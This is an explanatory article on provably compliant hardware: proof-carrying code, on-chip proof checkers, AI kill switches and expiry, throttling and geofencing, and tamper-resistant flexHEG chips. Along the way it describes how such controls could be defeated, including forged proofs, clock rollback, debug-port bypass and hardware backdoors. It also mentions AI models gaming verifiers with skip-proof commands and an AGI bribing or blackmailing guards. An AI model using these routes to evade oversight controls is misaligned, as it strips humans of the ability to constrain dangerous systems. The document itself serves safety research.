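# Provably compliant hardware: devices built so that they cannot break a formal rule

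## What provably compliant hardware is

Provably compliant hardware is a proposed class of physical devices that designers can prove will obey a rule written in mathematics. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, introduced the name in their 2023 paper *Provably Safe Systems*. The worst case they had in mind was an AI system more capable than any person, or a person with such a system, trying to use dangerous equipment to cause harm.

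Examples in a table of the paper include a lock that opens only for the right key and an aircraft that will not fly into a building, whoever is at the controls. Another is a GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most of the computing for AI) that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it complies with the chip's rules.

All of them go beyond a prohibition. The law already forbids pilots to fly into buildings, but a pilot can disobey it, and any punishment comes after the crash. The aircraft in the table would not respond to a command to fly into a building. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk from December of that year, said that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics rule the harm out, not that a judge would be persuaded. That is a very strong claim about a physical device, and much of the disagreement over the proposal concerns whether anyone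 could back it up.

### Five terms and how they nest

Tegmark and Omohundro build the proposal from five terms:

- A provably compliant system is anything that provably meets a formal specification, whether it consists of hardware, software, people and their institutions, or some mixture.
- Provably compliant hardware is the physical member of that family (its exact definition is a problem, as explained below).
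- Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a proof that running it satisfies a given specification.
- A provable contract is secure hardware that checks compliance with a formal specification before it allows an action.
- A provable meta-contract is secure hardware that controls the creation and alteration of provable contracts.

Suppose a government wants GPUs to run only programs that cannot copy themselves to other machines. A program that comes with a proof that it never copies itself this way is proof-carrying code. The provable contract is a circuit in the GPU that checks the proof before the processor starts, and the GPU as a whole is provably compliant hardware. If the government later wants a stricter rule, the new rule must pass a meta-contract. This is another piece of secure hardware, which accepts the rule only if, say, two agencies have signed it and it still forbids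 everything the old one forbade. The chip, the program and the agencies' procedure together could count as one provably compliant system.

Tegmark and Omohundro define provably compliant hardware in two ways that do not match. They describe it in one place as hardware whose operation is governed by a provable contract, and in another as hardware that provably meets a formal specification. The first definition concerns how the device is built, with a gatekeeper inside it, while the second concerns what has been proved about the whole device, whether or not it contains a gatekeeper.

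A plain mechanical lock might satisfy the specification wording if its maker could prove from its shape and materials that no wrong key turns it. It probably couldn't satisfy the contract wording, because nothing in it checks actions against a formal rule. Conversely, a provable contract could nominally govern a GPU that still breaks its specification. The gatekeeper circuit might check every proof correctly while a design fault lets code reach the processor by another path.

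The contract wording is also somewhat circular, because a provable contract is itself "secure hardware" and something must make that hardware secure. If its security rests on a proof, the contract wording depends on the specification wording. If it rests on careful engineering and testing, confidence in the whole device cannot exceed confidence in that engineering. The claim that a device physically cannot break its rule needs the stricter wording, with a proof that covers the entire device, including the gatekeeper.

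Omohundro's later essay *Regulating AGI* ties provable contracts to hardware even more loosely. In it, a provable contract is a set of constraints written in a formal language. Participants submit proposed actions with proofs, and proof-checking software executes an action if and only if its proof is valid. The software can run on secure hardware or on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

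### What a specification and a proof are

A formal specification is a rule stated in mathematical language, so that it is possible to prove or refute that a system meets it. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, give a small example from software. They apply the idea to AI agents, programs that book, buy and send things on someone's behalf. A family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. In ordinary English, the agent should keep to the budget, protect the passport and choose decent hotels. In the contract, with x standing for the task's records, this becomes:

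x.spent ≤ 2000, and x.discl ⊆ {consulate}, and x.rating(h) ≥ 7 for every booked hotel h

Here x.spent is the total committed in euros, including fees, and x.discl is the set of parties who have received the passport. A machine can test each clause, but it can't test whether a hotel is "decent", so the family and the agency agree beforehand on an AI model and a prompt to rate hotels out of ten, and they treat the recorded rating as the truth. The formal rule therefore concerns the records. If the model gives a dreary hotel an 8, the agent may book it without anyone breaking the contract.

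A formal proof is a sequence of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Finding one can mean searching an enormous space. There are 2^100 strings of a hundred binary symbols, about 10^30, and the number doubles with every symbol added. To check a candidate, a proof checker only has to confirm that each line is allowed. Tegmark compares a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. He cites a 350-line Python checker for Metamath, a simple formal language for mathematics, and Omohundro cites another of 708 lines.

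This difference in effort lets people leave the search to a party they do not trust, including an AI system that may be hostile. They have to trust the checker and understand the specification, but they do not have to understand the proof. In the travel example, the agency's agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission and has no qualifying rating. The agent would have to prove a false statement, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails without the checker needing any information about the commission.

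Finding proofs has become much easier since 2023. In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems could prove that existing code met its specification in 96% of test cases, up from 68% a year before. When the AI had to write both the code and the proof, it succeeded in 82% of cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures are from November 2025 and cover only software, so they don't show how easily an AI system could prove something about a lock or an aircraft.

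### What formal verification establishes

Formal verification uses a machine-checked proof to show that a model of a system meets its formal specification. The proof guarantees that the system itself follows the rule only if the model describes the system correctly and the stated assumptions about its surroundings hold.

An example in *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) shows how narrow such a result can be. The example is a short program in the machine language of the DEC Alpha processor that adds up the integers in a list. Necula described the processor as an abstract machine, a mathematical account of what each instruction does to the registers and the memory. Under his theorem, any program that has a valid proof and starts in a state meeting the stated conditions reads only memory locations that the rules count as valid, and if it finishes, its final state meets the stated result. For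 the adding program, the stated result was that the answer is an integer, not that it is the correct sum, so a program that returned zero for every list would have passed. The theorem also did not cover the physical chip, which might have had a flaw that the abstract machine lacked.

The model gap is the difference between the mathematical model and the physical device. Omohundro pointed to it long before the 2023 paper, warning in *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) that "proofs are only as good as the accuracy of the model". In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), he wrote that purely digital systems allow precise constraints, but physical ones allow only probabilistic constraints, since a cosmic ray might flip a bit of memory. On this account, the best available result is a strict upper limit on the probability of harm, which is weaker than the claim that the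 laws of physics exclude harm.

The blogger Bayesian Investor (2023) found the general strategy plausible in his review, *Provably Safe AI*. In the LessWrong version, he added that proofs about hardware seem different from proofs about software, because it is uncertain how well a theorem prover can observe the hardware. He thought this a fairly minor issue but disliked the paper's claim to mathematical certainty. Omohundro replied in the comments that only mathematical proof and the laws of physics provide absolute guarantees, and that a safe infrastructure should rest on both.

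People who write about the governance of AI chips often use "verification" in another sense. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a taxonomy of twenty mechanisms, uses it to mean showing that a claim of compliance is true, and separates it from monitoring (detecting what chips are doing) and enforcement (constraining or penalising what they do). In this sense, an inspector can verify a claim by reading a trustworthy log, without proving a theorem. Provably compliant hardware belongs mainly under enforcement.

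### Terms from computer security

A digital signature is a number that the holder of a secret key computes from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the keyholder signed that exact message, but the check does not show whether the message is true or wise. Omohundro (2014), in *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of digital cash, where a signature guarantees that the owner authorised a payment but cannot stop the owner from spending the same money twice. Necula made a similar point about programs. A signature can show that a trusted person or compiler produced the code, but trusted people make mistakes or occasionally act in bad faith. A safety proof is about the code itself, so it does not depend on who wrote the code.

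When a device with secure boot starts, a small program fixed in the chip checks the signature on the next piece of software and hands over control only if the signature is valid. That software checks the next piece in the same way, and so on. The device ends up running only software that the holder of the signing key approved, though that software may still contain bugs.

A device's root of trust is the part that every other security claim assumes works correctly, and no other part checks it. Omohundro illustrates the danger with a demonstration by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the UNIX operating system. Thompson described a compiler (the program that turns source code into machine code) that inserted a back door into UNIX and built the same behaviour into every new copy of itself that it compiled. The source code of both programs was clean, so a proof that the source was correct would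 have missed the back door. Omohundro proposes starting with a proof checker short enough for people to inspect directly, then using it to build trust in larger systems. In a GPU of the kind in the 2023 table, the root of trust would have to include the circuit that runs the checker and the wiring that keeps unchecked code out.

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity, its software or its state. It lets someone far away find out what is running on a machine before relying on it. In Ciliberto and colleagues' scheme, the family and the travel agency both use remote attestation to confirm which version of the checking software is running before they sign their contract. The statement can be trusted only while the device's key stays secret and its root of trust works as intended.

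A threat model sets out what an attacker is assumed to know, have and be able to do. Calling a lock secure means little without specifying the thief's tools and time. Omohundro mentions an experiment in which one virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others) recovered a secret decryption key from another. Both used the same instruction cache, a small, fast memory in the processor, where the second machine's activity left traces. A proof that the machines were separate could be valid but give no protection against this attack if it left out the cache.

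### Where the idea came from

Proof-carrying code is the oldest component. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, to run untrusted programs safely without monitoring every step. The kernel publishes a safety policy, the program's supplier provides a proof that the program obeys it, and the kernel checks the proof. Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that sort network traffic. The early policies were modest, and Appel and Felten (2001) describe a system that limited which memory addresses a program could read, write and execute. They extended the method to a wider range of policies, and to whether the host computer meets its own obligations under the policy.

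Omohundro came to the idea differently, out of concern about autonomous AI. His 2011 slides list properties that designers should be able to prove of an early AI system, the first being that it runs only on specified hardware. The slides also note that the hardware of the day was not designed for accurate formal modelling. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that rational systems tend to protect themselves, replicate and acquire resources, and proposes starting with limited systems that are provably safe. Each system would help to design a less limited successor and prove it safe. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (Omohundro, 2013) compares this process to using a wooden frame to support a stone arch until the arch can stand.

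By 2014 Omohundro had added smart contracts, which are agreements written as programs that execute themselves. Nick Szabo had proposed them in the 1990s. Omohundro called them a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints on AI systems. The 2023 paper combined these ideas and moved the check into the physical device.

The move also changed who wants the check. In Necula's scheme, the host computer checks programs to protect itself, so its owner has good reason to leave the checker alone. But the owner of a GPU may be the person the rule has to stop, so the chip's threat model has to include an attacker who can take it home and open it.

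Tegmark and Omohundro hold that designers can and must prove dangerous devices compliant, because only a proof will withstand an adversary cleverer than the designers. Others regard tested, tamper-resistant limits as the realistic aim. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), for example, proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and an auxiliary guard processor to AI chips. Sceptics object that proofs cannot deliver the promised security for physical devices, because each proof applies to a model of the device and an attacker can look for places where the device differs from that model.

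## The case for devices that cannot break their rules

In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) plan for an adversary cleverer than its overseers. They expect every artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's) to hack computers at least as well as the best human hackers. They also expect it to be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard dangerous equipment. Guards and monitoring software work only against attacks that someone has foreseen or notices in time, and a cleverer attacker will look for attacks that no one will foresee or notice in time.

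But no adversary, however intelligent, can validly derive a false statement from true axioms or make a machine do what the laws of physics rule out. Tegmark and Omohundro want to base safety on these two limits. Suppose a DNA synthesiser cannot start until a circuit inside it has checked a proof that the requested sequence meets a safety rule. An attacker who wants a forbidden sequence would then need a valid proof of a false statement, and no such proof exists.

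### Why Tegmark and Omohundro reject weaker safeguards

They value ordinary safety work but don't think it would be enough against such an adversary. Testing can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show that none remains. Training a model on human preferences makes bad answers rarer, but they cite a theoretical result that adversarial prompts can still bring out any behaviour that training weakens without removing. Careful companies don't solve the problem either, because other people can get hold of their models. When Meta gave academics access to a language model, its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaked within a week. An anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity.

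Anyone who has a copy of a model can try to strip out its safeguards. But the copy does no harm until it runs on a chip and its output leads to action in the world, so Tegmark and Omohundro put their checks at those points. In one of their examples, terrorists use an AI system to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under their scheme, without a proof of safety, data-centre GPUs would not run the design program, the synthesiser would not make the DNA and the drones would not take off. The terrorists need all these devices, so blocking any one of them could stop the attack.

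They list nuclear weapons and biohazard laboratories first among the things to protect, followed by GPUs, the factories that make them and those factories' supply chains. They also worry about leaving decisions such as a nuclear launch to a small group of people, because an AI system could manipulate them. They propose using secure hardware to enforce precise conditions for each action.

The logic is hard to fault if the safety rule forbids the right things and a valid proof is the only way to make the device act. Both conditions are difficult to meet, and the second depends on how the device is built.

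### A device that runs only proof-carrying code

Consider a chip that holds a formal specification in protected memory and has a proof checker between its input and its processor. A program has to pass through five steps:

1. The supplier sends the code and a proof together.
2. The chip works out, from the code and the stored specification, the exact statement that the proof has to establish.
3. The checker goes through the proof and confirms that every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines, and that the last line is the required statement.
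4. The chip locks the accepted code in memory so that nothing can alter it.
5. The processor executes the locked code.

If the proof fails, the chip discards the program before it reaches the processor. The chip has to derive the statement to be proved itself, because otherwise a supplier could attach a valid proof of something irrelevant, such as 2 + 2 = 4, to a program that wipes the disk.

Most of this sequence is well established in software, where the supplier creates the proof when compiling the program, as *Certificate size reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code* (2010) describes. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) explains that the supplier can avoid sending a bulky proof by sending just enough hints for a specialised checker to reconstruct it. For a simple property such as type safety (never treating a number as a memory address, for instance), the hints can be labels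 on the data, and Java checks its compiled programs this way. Tegmark and Omohundro expect checking to slow programs only a little, because an operating system could remember which programs it has already checked.

*Mathematical Foundations for Peer-to-Peer Lattice Computation* (2026) goes a step further by sketching a loader on the chip itself that would check a proof before any firmware (low-level control software) runs. The proof would show that the operation a program uses to merge partial results gives the same answer regardless of their order or grouping. This property is narrow, and the paper presents the loader as a goal rather than a deployed system.

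Several other things must hold before the five steps guarantee anything.

The checker must be impossible to alter. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI systems write the code and the proofs but never the checker. One way to protect the checker is to build it into circuitry that no software can rewrite, but then the owner can't fix a bug in it without replacing the chip.

The code that runs must be exactly the code that passed the check. Without the lock in step 4, an attacker could submit a harmless program, wait for the chip to accept it and then overwrite it. Storing the results of earlier checks to save time creates a similar weakness. The chip must tie each stored approval to the exact bits of the program, and it must protect the list of approvals as carefully as it protects the checker. A program that generates new code while running must either send that code through the checker or not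 run it.

The checker must control the only route to the execution units, the circuits that carry out instructions. Chips often have a debugging port, and other components may be able to write directly to the memory a chip uses. An attacker who can start a program through either one can bypass the checker.

The rule also needs protection. An attacker who cannot prove that a program meets the rule might replace the rule with "0 = 0", which every program meets. The provable meta-contract is meant to prevent this. If it accepts only rules at least as strict as the old one, nobody can loosen a rule, even to correct one that is too strict. If some person or body has the power to loosen rules, the attacker will try to use or steal that power.

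Programs also change. *Some Issues on Incremental Abstraction-Carrying Code* considers suppliers who periodically update code that the recipient has already checked. The earlier approval does not cover the new version, so the device needs new evidence for the parts that changed.

### A program accepted and a program refused

Suppose the specification concerns a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory, with 1,024 entries numbered 0 to 1,023. The rule is that no program may write outside it. A supplier submits a program that takes a number n, which the device limits to at most 1,024, and writes a zero to entry i for every i from 0 to n − 1. The chip works out that the proof must establish this statement:

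for all whole numbers i and n, if 0 ≤ i ≤ n − 1 and n ≤ 1,024, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 1,023

The proof covers every permitted value of n in a few lines. Since n is at most 1,024, n − 1 is at most 1,023. Since i is at most n − 1, i is at most 1,023, and the statement assumes that i is at least 0. The checker accepts the proof, and the program runs.

A second supplier makes a common mistake and runs the loop from 0 to n. The chip now requires a proof of a different statement:

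for all whole numbers i and n, if 0 ≤ i ≤ n and n ≤ 1,024, then 0 ≤ i ≤ 1,023

This is false because when i = n = 1,024, both conditions hold but the conclusion would be that 1,024 is at most 1,023. The program would write just past the end of the buffer and overwrite whatever was stored there. No valid proof exists, so the chip rejects the program.

The faulty program works for every n from 0 to 1,023. Someone who tested it with a thousand different values could easily miss the one that fails, but the attempted proof fails even if nobody thinks of that value.

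The first program's safety depends on the assumption that the device limits n. Without that limit, it would be unsafe too, since a user could enter 2,000. The supplier would have to add a line that rejects large values before the chip could accept the program.

A sound checker has to use the processor's arithmetic, which can differ from the ordinary arithmetic in the proof above. In 32-bit unsigned arithmetic, which processors commonly use for whole numbers, subtracting 1 from 0 gives 4,294,967,295. If the first program decides whether to continue by testing whether i ≤ n − 1, it will run far past the buffer when n is 0, which cannot happen in ordinary arithmetic. The checker would reject the program until the supplier changed the test to i < n.

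### What happened when Linux tried it

Linux has a very similar problem. It lets users load small programs, in a format called eBPF, into its kernel. The kernel first checks that each program is safe, but the check is crude and rejects many safe programs. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that stores two records back to back in an 800-byte buffer. If the first record is u bytes long, the second starts at position u and is at most 800 − u bytes long, so it ends by position 800.

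The kernel's analysis tracks the start and the length separately. Each lies between 0 and 800, so the analysis calculates that the second record might end at 1,600, and the kernel rejects the program. Two research projects, the eBPF Certificate Framework and Proof-Carrying BPF, let a supplier respond to a rejection with a proof that the program is safe. The kernel generates the conditions that would have to hold for the program to overrun the buffer, and software outside the kernel searches for a proof that this is impossible. For the two records, the proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. Thousands of safe programs that Linux used to reject have passed this way.

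This supports Tegmark and Omohundro's claim that a system can accept proofs from suppliers it doesn't trust. But Cai and colleagues found 13 previously unknown bugs in the eBPF Certificate Framework's checker, including invalid algebra rules and steps where it accepted the supplier's conclusion without testing it. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof that the checker would accept, and so get an unsafe program into the kernel.

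The faulty checker has about 5,000 lines of code, far more than the few hundred in the Metamath checker that Tegmark often cites. It recognises 50 kinds of proof step, some of which carry out whole calculations. A simpler checker would need every calculation spelled out, so the designers had to balance the checker's complexity against the length of the proofs. A hardware designer would face the same choice. *A Tool for the Certification of PLCs based on a Coq Semantics* (2011) had already listed the growth of checkers and the need for an exact account of what programs mean as known problems with proof-carrying code.

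Cai and colleagues replaced the checker with Keel, which they proved correct. Keel accepts a proof only if the claim is true in the processor's arithmetic, and it makes no memory errors. It also finishes in time proportional to the size of its input, so an attacker cannot tie up the kernel with an enormous or malformed proof. In tests, Keel rejected the forged proofs, accepted every valid proof that the old checker accepted, and ran 1.3 times as fast overall.

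Keel strengthens the case for proof, because formal verification exposed errors that the original developers had missed. It still relies on unproven components, including the part of the kernel that specifies what must be proved and the compiler that turns Keel into machine code. Its threat model also assumes that the attacker controls only the submitted proof, whereas the owner of a GPU could attack the chip as well.

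### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable AGI, and they support this with the logician Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his incompleteness theorems. The theorem concerns first-order logic, the standard language for stating axioms. A model of some axioms is any mathematical structure in which they are all true. Gödel proved that any statement true in every model of the axioms can be proved from those axioms.

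They argue that a safety property with no proof must be false in some model. Because computers have a finite number of states, there must then be a way to violate the property. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it, and a malicious one will then exploit it. They conclude that people should rely only on devices for which a safety proof exists.

The step from "no proof" to "a violation exists" is correct for a finite device if the axioms specify its possible starting states and, for each state and input, what it can do next. Showing this doesn't require Gödel. A checker can list the starting states, add every state the device can reach in one step from a listed state, and repeat until there is nothing to add. The process must end because there are finitely many states. The list is a proof of safety unless it contains a forbidden state, in which case the path to that state is a violation.

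If the axioms describe a device incompletely, it may be safe and still have no safety proof. Suppose the device in the buffer example limits n to 1,024 but the axioms don't mention the limit. The correct loop then has no safety proof, because the axioms also fit a device that allows n = 2,000. The violation would occur on that other device, but an attacker would have nothing to exploit on the real one.

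The restriction to finite devices matters too. A computer with unlimited memory could search through all proofs from some standard axioms for mathematics and write outside the buffer if it ever found a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, it will never break the rule, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that nobody can prove this from those axioms. A real computer running the same program would eventually run out of memory, and a complete list of its states would show whether it ever breaks the rule.

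No one could list every state of even a small device, since one kilobyte of memory has 2^8,192 possible states, or about 10^2,466. A good proof covers a huge number of states at once, as the proof about the loop did, but some safe devices may have no proof short enough to use. If every safe finite system had a proof of reasonable length compared with its description, the classes of computational problems called NP and PSPACE would be the same, and most computer scientists believe they are different.

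When a search for a proof fails, the device may be unsafe, the shortest proof may be too long, or the search may have missed a proof that exists. A chip designed to be safe should refuse the program in all three cases. But the theorem doesn't show that an attacker could defeat every device that nobody has proved safe.

The proposed devices themselves rely on security that nobody has proved in this absolute sense. Provable contracts would check digital signatures, and with the usual signature schemes an attacker could in principle guess the bits of a valid forgery. Cryptographers trust these schemes because guessing would take far too long and nobody knows a fast enough alternative, but they have not proved that none exists. If every unproved safety property had to be treated as broken, Tegmark and Omohundro would have to give up the signatures too.

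Assumptions about a problem's difficulty can be wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI claimed in October 2026 to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-assumed limit on how quickly any algorithm can solve a certain problem. Even if the disproof is right, it does not by itself break a signature scheme, but it is a reason to treat this part of the device as well-supported engineering, not as a proven theorem.

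Finally, the completeness theorem covers only structures in which the axioms are true, so it does not apply to a device that they misdescribe. Suppose the axioms state that writing to one entry of the buffer changes only that entry, but a manufacturing fault makes a write to entry 7 also change a memory cell outside the buffer. The proof about the loop is still valid, but on this chip the loop causes a forbidden change. This is the model gap, and a longer or more careful proof from the same axioms would not close it.

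### Proposed uses

Tegmark and Omohundro list several uses for AI hardware, most of them with rules that look easy to state:

- Mortal AI has an expiry date. The chip contains a trusted clock and will not run the program after that date.
- Geofenced AI works only in permitted places. The chip measures its location with a satellite-navigation module.
- Throttled AI needs a steady supply of cryptographic tokens, an early form of the metered licences in later proposals. Tegmark and Omohundro credit the idea to Anthony Aguirre.
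- An AI kill switch uses tokens that soon expire, so whoever issues them can shut down every system that depends on them.
- A least-privilege guarantee gives each program or user access only to the information and resources needed for its task.

The last is more of a research question, as they ask whether anyone can formally specify the principle. They ask the same about general principles for AI, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics.

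In the expiry example, the chip only has to compare today's date with the expiry date. Proving that the comparison works is trivial, and almost all the difficulty lies in securing the clock. If an attacker can set the clock back, the chip will run the expired program while following its rule perfectly. A geofenced chip that receives a false location has the same problem. For these uses, security depends much less on a proof about the program than on trustworthy information about the outside world.

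Software could benefit sooner. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, that private messages stay private and that thieves cannot exploit flaws in a blockchain. In November 2025, Tegmark said that his team was verifying the messaging app Signal.

They also want to secure critical infrastructure, and mention that for 15 years the code preventing an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock proved to open only for the correct code would not have helped much, because that property does not exclude a code that anyone might guess. The specification would also need a rule about how people choose codes.

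### How the forecast about automated proof has fared

The scheme depends on AI systems finding proofs, because people are too slow. Human experts had verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, but Tegmark and Omohundro describe the effort as gargantuan. In 2023 the best result they could cite was an AI system that proved 82.6% of the theorems in a Metamath collection. They suspected that machine learning was about to change automated proof as it had changed other fields after 2014, and they rejected the view that full automation would take decades. Tegmark repeated the prediction in December 2023. The following summer, *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024) reported that many researchers expected that in about two years AI systems would prove theorems as well as people with PhDs.

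The forecast has done very well in mathematics. Much of the progress involves Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs for a computer to check. Lean FRO, the non-profit organisation that develops it, records that an AI system called Aristotle used Lean to reach the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company had formulated its results fully in Lean.

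On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that within a day, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both the statement and the proof.

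This is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro described, in which people accept a proof that they cannot read and whose source they do not have to trust. Checking the proof took much less time than finding it. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), Alpöge began serious work on 6 October and reached the breakthrough on 15 November, while one independent checker accepted the proof in about 3 minutes and another in about 28.

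But the people who checked the proof used more than one program. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, and that programmers have written its kernel, the small part that checks proofs, in several languages because different versions are unlikely to share a bug. According to Mint, two of the checkers have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The checking also used an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. A chip could use similar precautions, for example by carrying several independent checkers and refusing any program that one of them rejects. That would make the chip larger and give its designers more to get right.

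The checkers also had to make sure that Alpöge had proved the right statement. Mathlib already contained a standard definition of the Riemann Hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that his statement matched it (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, found that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no extra assumptions. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians.

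A computer-checked proof can differ from the paper that describes it, as happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Hindustan Times reports that in October 2026 Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch probably does no harm here, but a similar one in a device's proof would give an owner who read the paper and installed the code the wrong idea of what the proof covered.

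Progress on verified code is harder to judge. The success rates that Tegmark gave in November 2025 come from Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*. "Vericoding" means giving an AI model a formal specification and having it write both the program and the proof. The rates that Tegmark quoted count a task as solved if at least one of the tested models solved it, and the best single model did noticeably worse:

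| Task | Best single model | At least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the proof of an existing Dafny program | 89% | 96% |
| Write a program and proof in Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Write a program and proof in Rust | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Write a program and proof in Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The higher figures are more relevant for a proof-checking device, because a supplier can run every available model and submit whichever proof works. The checker rejects the rest. A low success rate is inconvenient but not dangerous, since the device won't run a program without a valid proof.

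The tasks were small, though, and most had solutions of under 100 lines. The longer a model's solution was, the more likely it was to be wrong. The 96% figure is for an even narrower task, described in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The models received finished programs with some of the proof hints missing and had to restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the program. They did not have to design the software or decide what it should do.

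Some of the successes were also less useful than they looked. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language. In such cases a model could write a trivial program and correctly prove that it met the specification. They also had to screen for models that inserted commands telling the verifier to skip part of the proof. A device would have to reject those commands.

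These results come from models available in 2025, and the mathematical results of 2026 suggest that newer models would do much better. But *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that no benchmark for verified code in Lean or Rust had yet become standard, so there is no long series of comparable results. Goldhaber and Omohundro had described a hopeful scenario in which a model released in 2025 would rewrite the world's software and quickly eliminate its vulnerabilities. The bugs that Cai and colleagues described in November 2026, in a program built only to check proofs, show that this has not happened.

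### The problems that remain

Tegmark and Omohundro end their paper with a list of unsolved problems. AI systems have made the most progress on the first, which is to automate formal verification, and Tegmark's group has helped to build a large verification benchmark, which was also on the list. Some of the other problems also concern software. Tegmark and Omohundro want methods for proving that the probability of a bad outcome stays below a given limit, and for verifying quantum computers. They also want to automate the extraction of algorithms from neural networks, because they expect the most powerful deployed systems to be ordinary verified code.

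Most of the remaining problems involve the physical world. One is to develop a general theory of provably compliant hardware that covers everything from locks and motors to DNA synthesisers. Tegmark and Omohundro propose treating a physical system as an approximate computation, then working out how large the errors can be and how they would affect its behaviour. This would produce a guarantee with a margin of error.

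Tegmark and Omohundro would also like proof that a device can detect every physically possible attack. It might contain sensors for temperature, pressure, radiation and electric and magnetic fields, and erase its keys (zeroisation) or destroy dangerous material when they detect an intruder. But an attacker who only wants to disable the device could set off the sensors on purpose. The reliability of the sensors is another unsolved problem. Someone might hack a single camera, so Tegmark and Omohundro suggest comparing several sensors, and they ask for a formal way to measure how reliable the combination is.

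They also describe an attack during manufacturing, in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges the capacitor until it opens a back door. They want factories that provably cannot make such changes, and chips designed so that an inspection would reveal them. They also want networks that stay secure when an attacker has compromised some of the devices. The computing pioneer John von Neumann showed how to build reliable systems from parts that fail at random, but an attacker would choose which parts fail and when.

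One of their challenges is political. A company that builds superintelligence first might take control of its government, and no amount of technical safety work would then be enough. They therefore want institutions that are designed as carefully as the hardware and can resist very capable adversaries.

Goldhaber and Omohundro acknowledge that replacing insecure hardware will be a much larger project than replacing software. They call for formal versions of mechanical, electrical and chemical engineering, all grounded in physics, and for small demonstrations such as a provably secure camera system. In the discussion below their document, Omohundro said that provably unbreakable hardware had to come before the more ambitious social uses. A commenter with experience in cryptography doubted the timetable, because cryptographers had needed decades to define security properties that seemed much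 simpler.

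## The case for hardware limits that are tested rather than proved

David Dalrymple, a computer scientist also known as davidad, first imagined an AI chip that would enforce rules agreed between governments, contain no software bugs and resist every physical attack. The chip would never have to report to anyone, so no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. Some of its rules would limit what later rules could do, much as a provable meta-contract would.

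By 2025 Dalrymple, James Petrie, Onni Aarne and Nora Ammann had concluded that early versions of such a chip probably couldn't meet this standard. They write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that its rule checks, update process and tamper protection would all have to be essentially flawless, and that nobody could justify that much trust in a technology before it was widely used. Limits on later rules would also require someone to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language, then fix the definitions in low-level software that no one could correct.

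*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) keeps most of the hardware proposed for provable compliance but sets a lower standard. It requires only that breaking the rules not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. Confidence in these devices, called flexHEGs, would come from published designs, certification, inspections and testers who try to break them. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned the work.

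### The parts of a flexHEG device

The AI chip is an ordinary accelerator, such as a GPU, that does the developer's computing. Its manufacturer may keep the design secret, so the other parts should work even if outsiders can't inspect the design.

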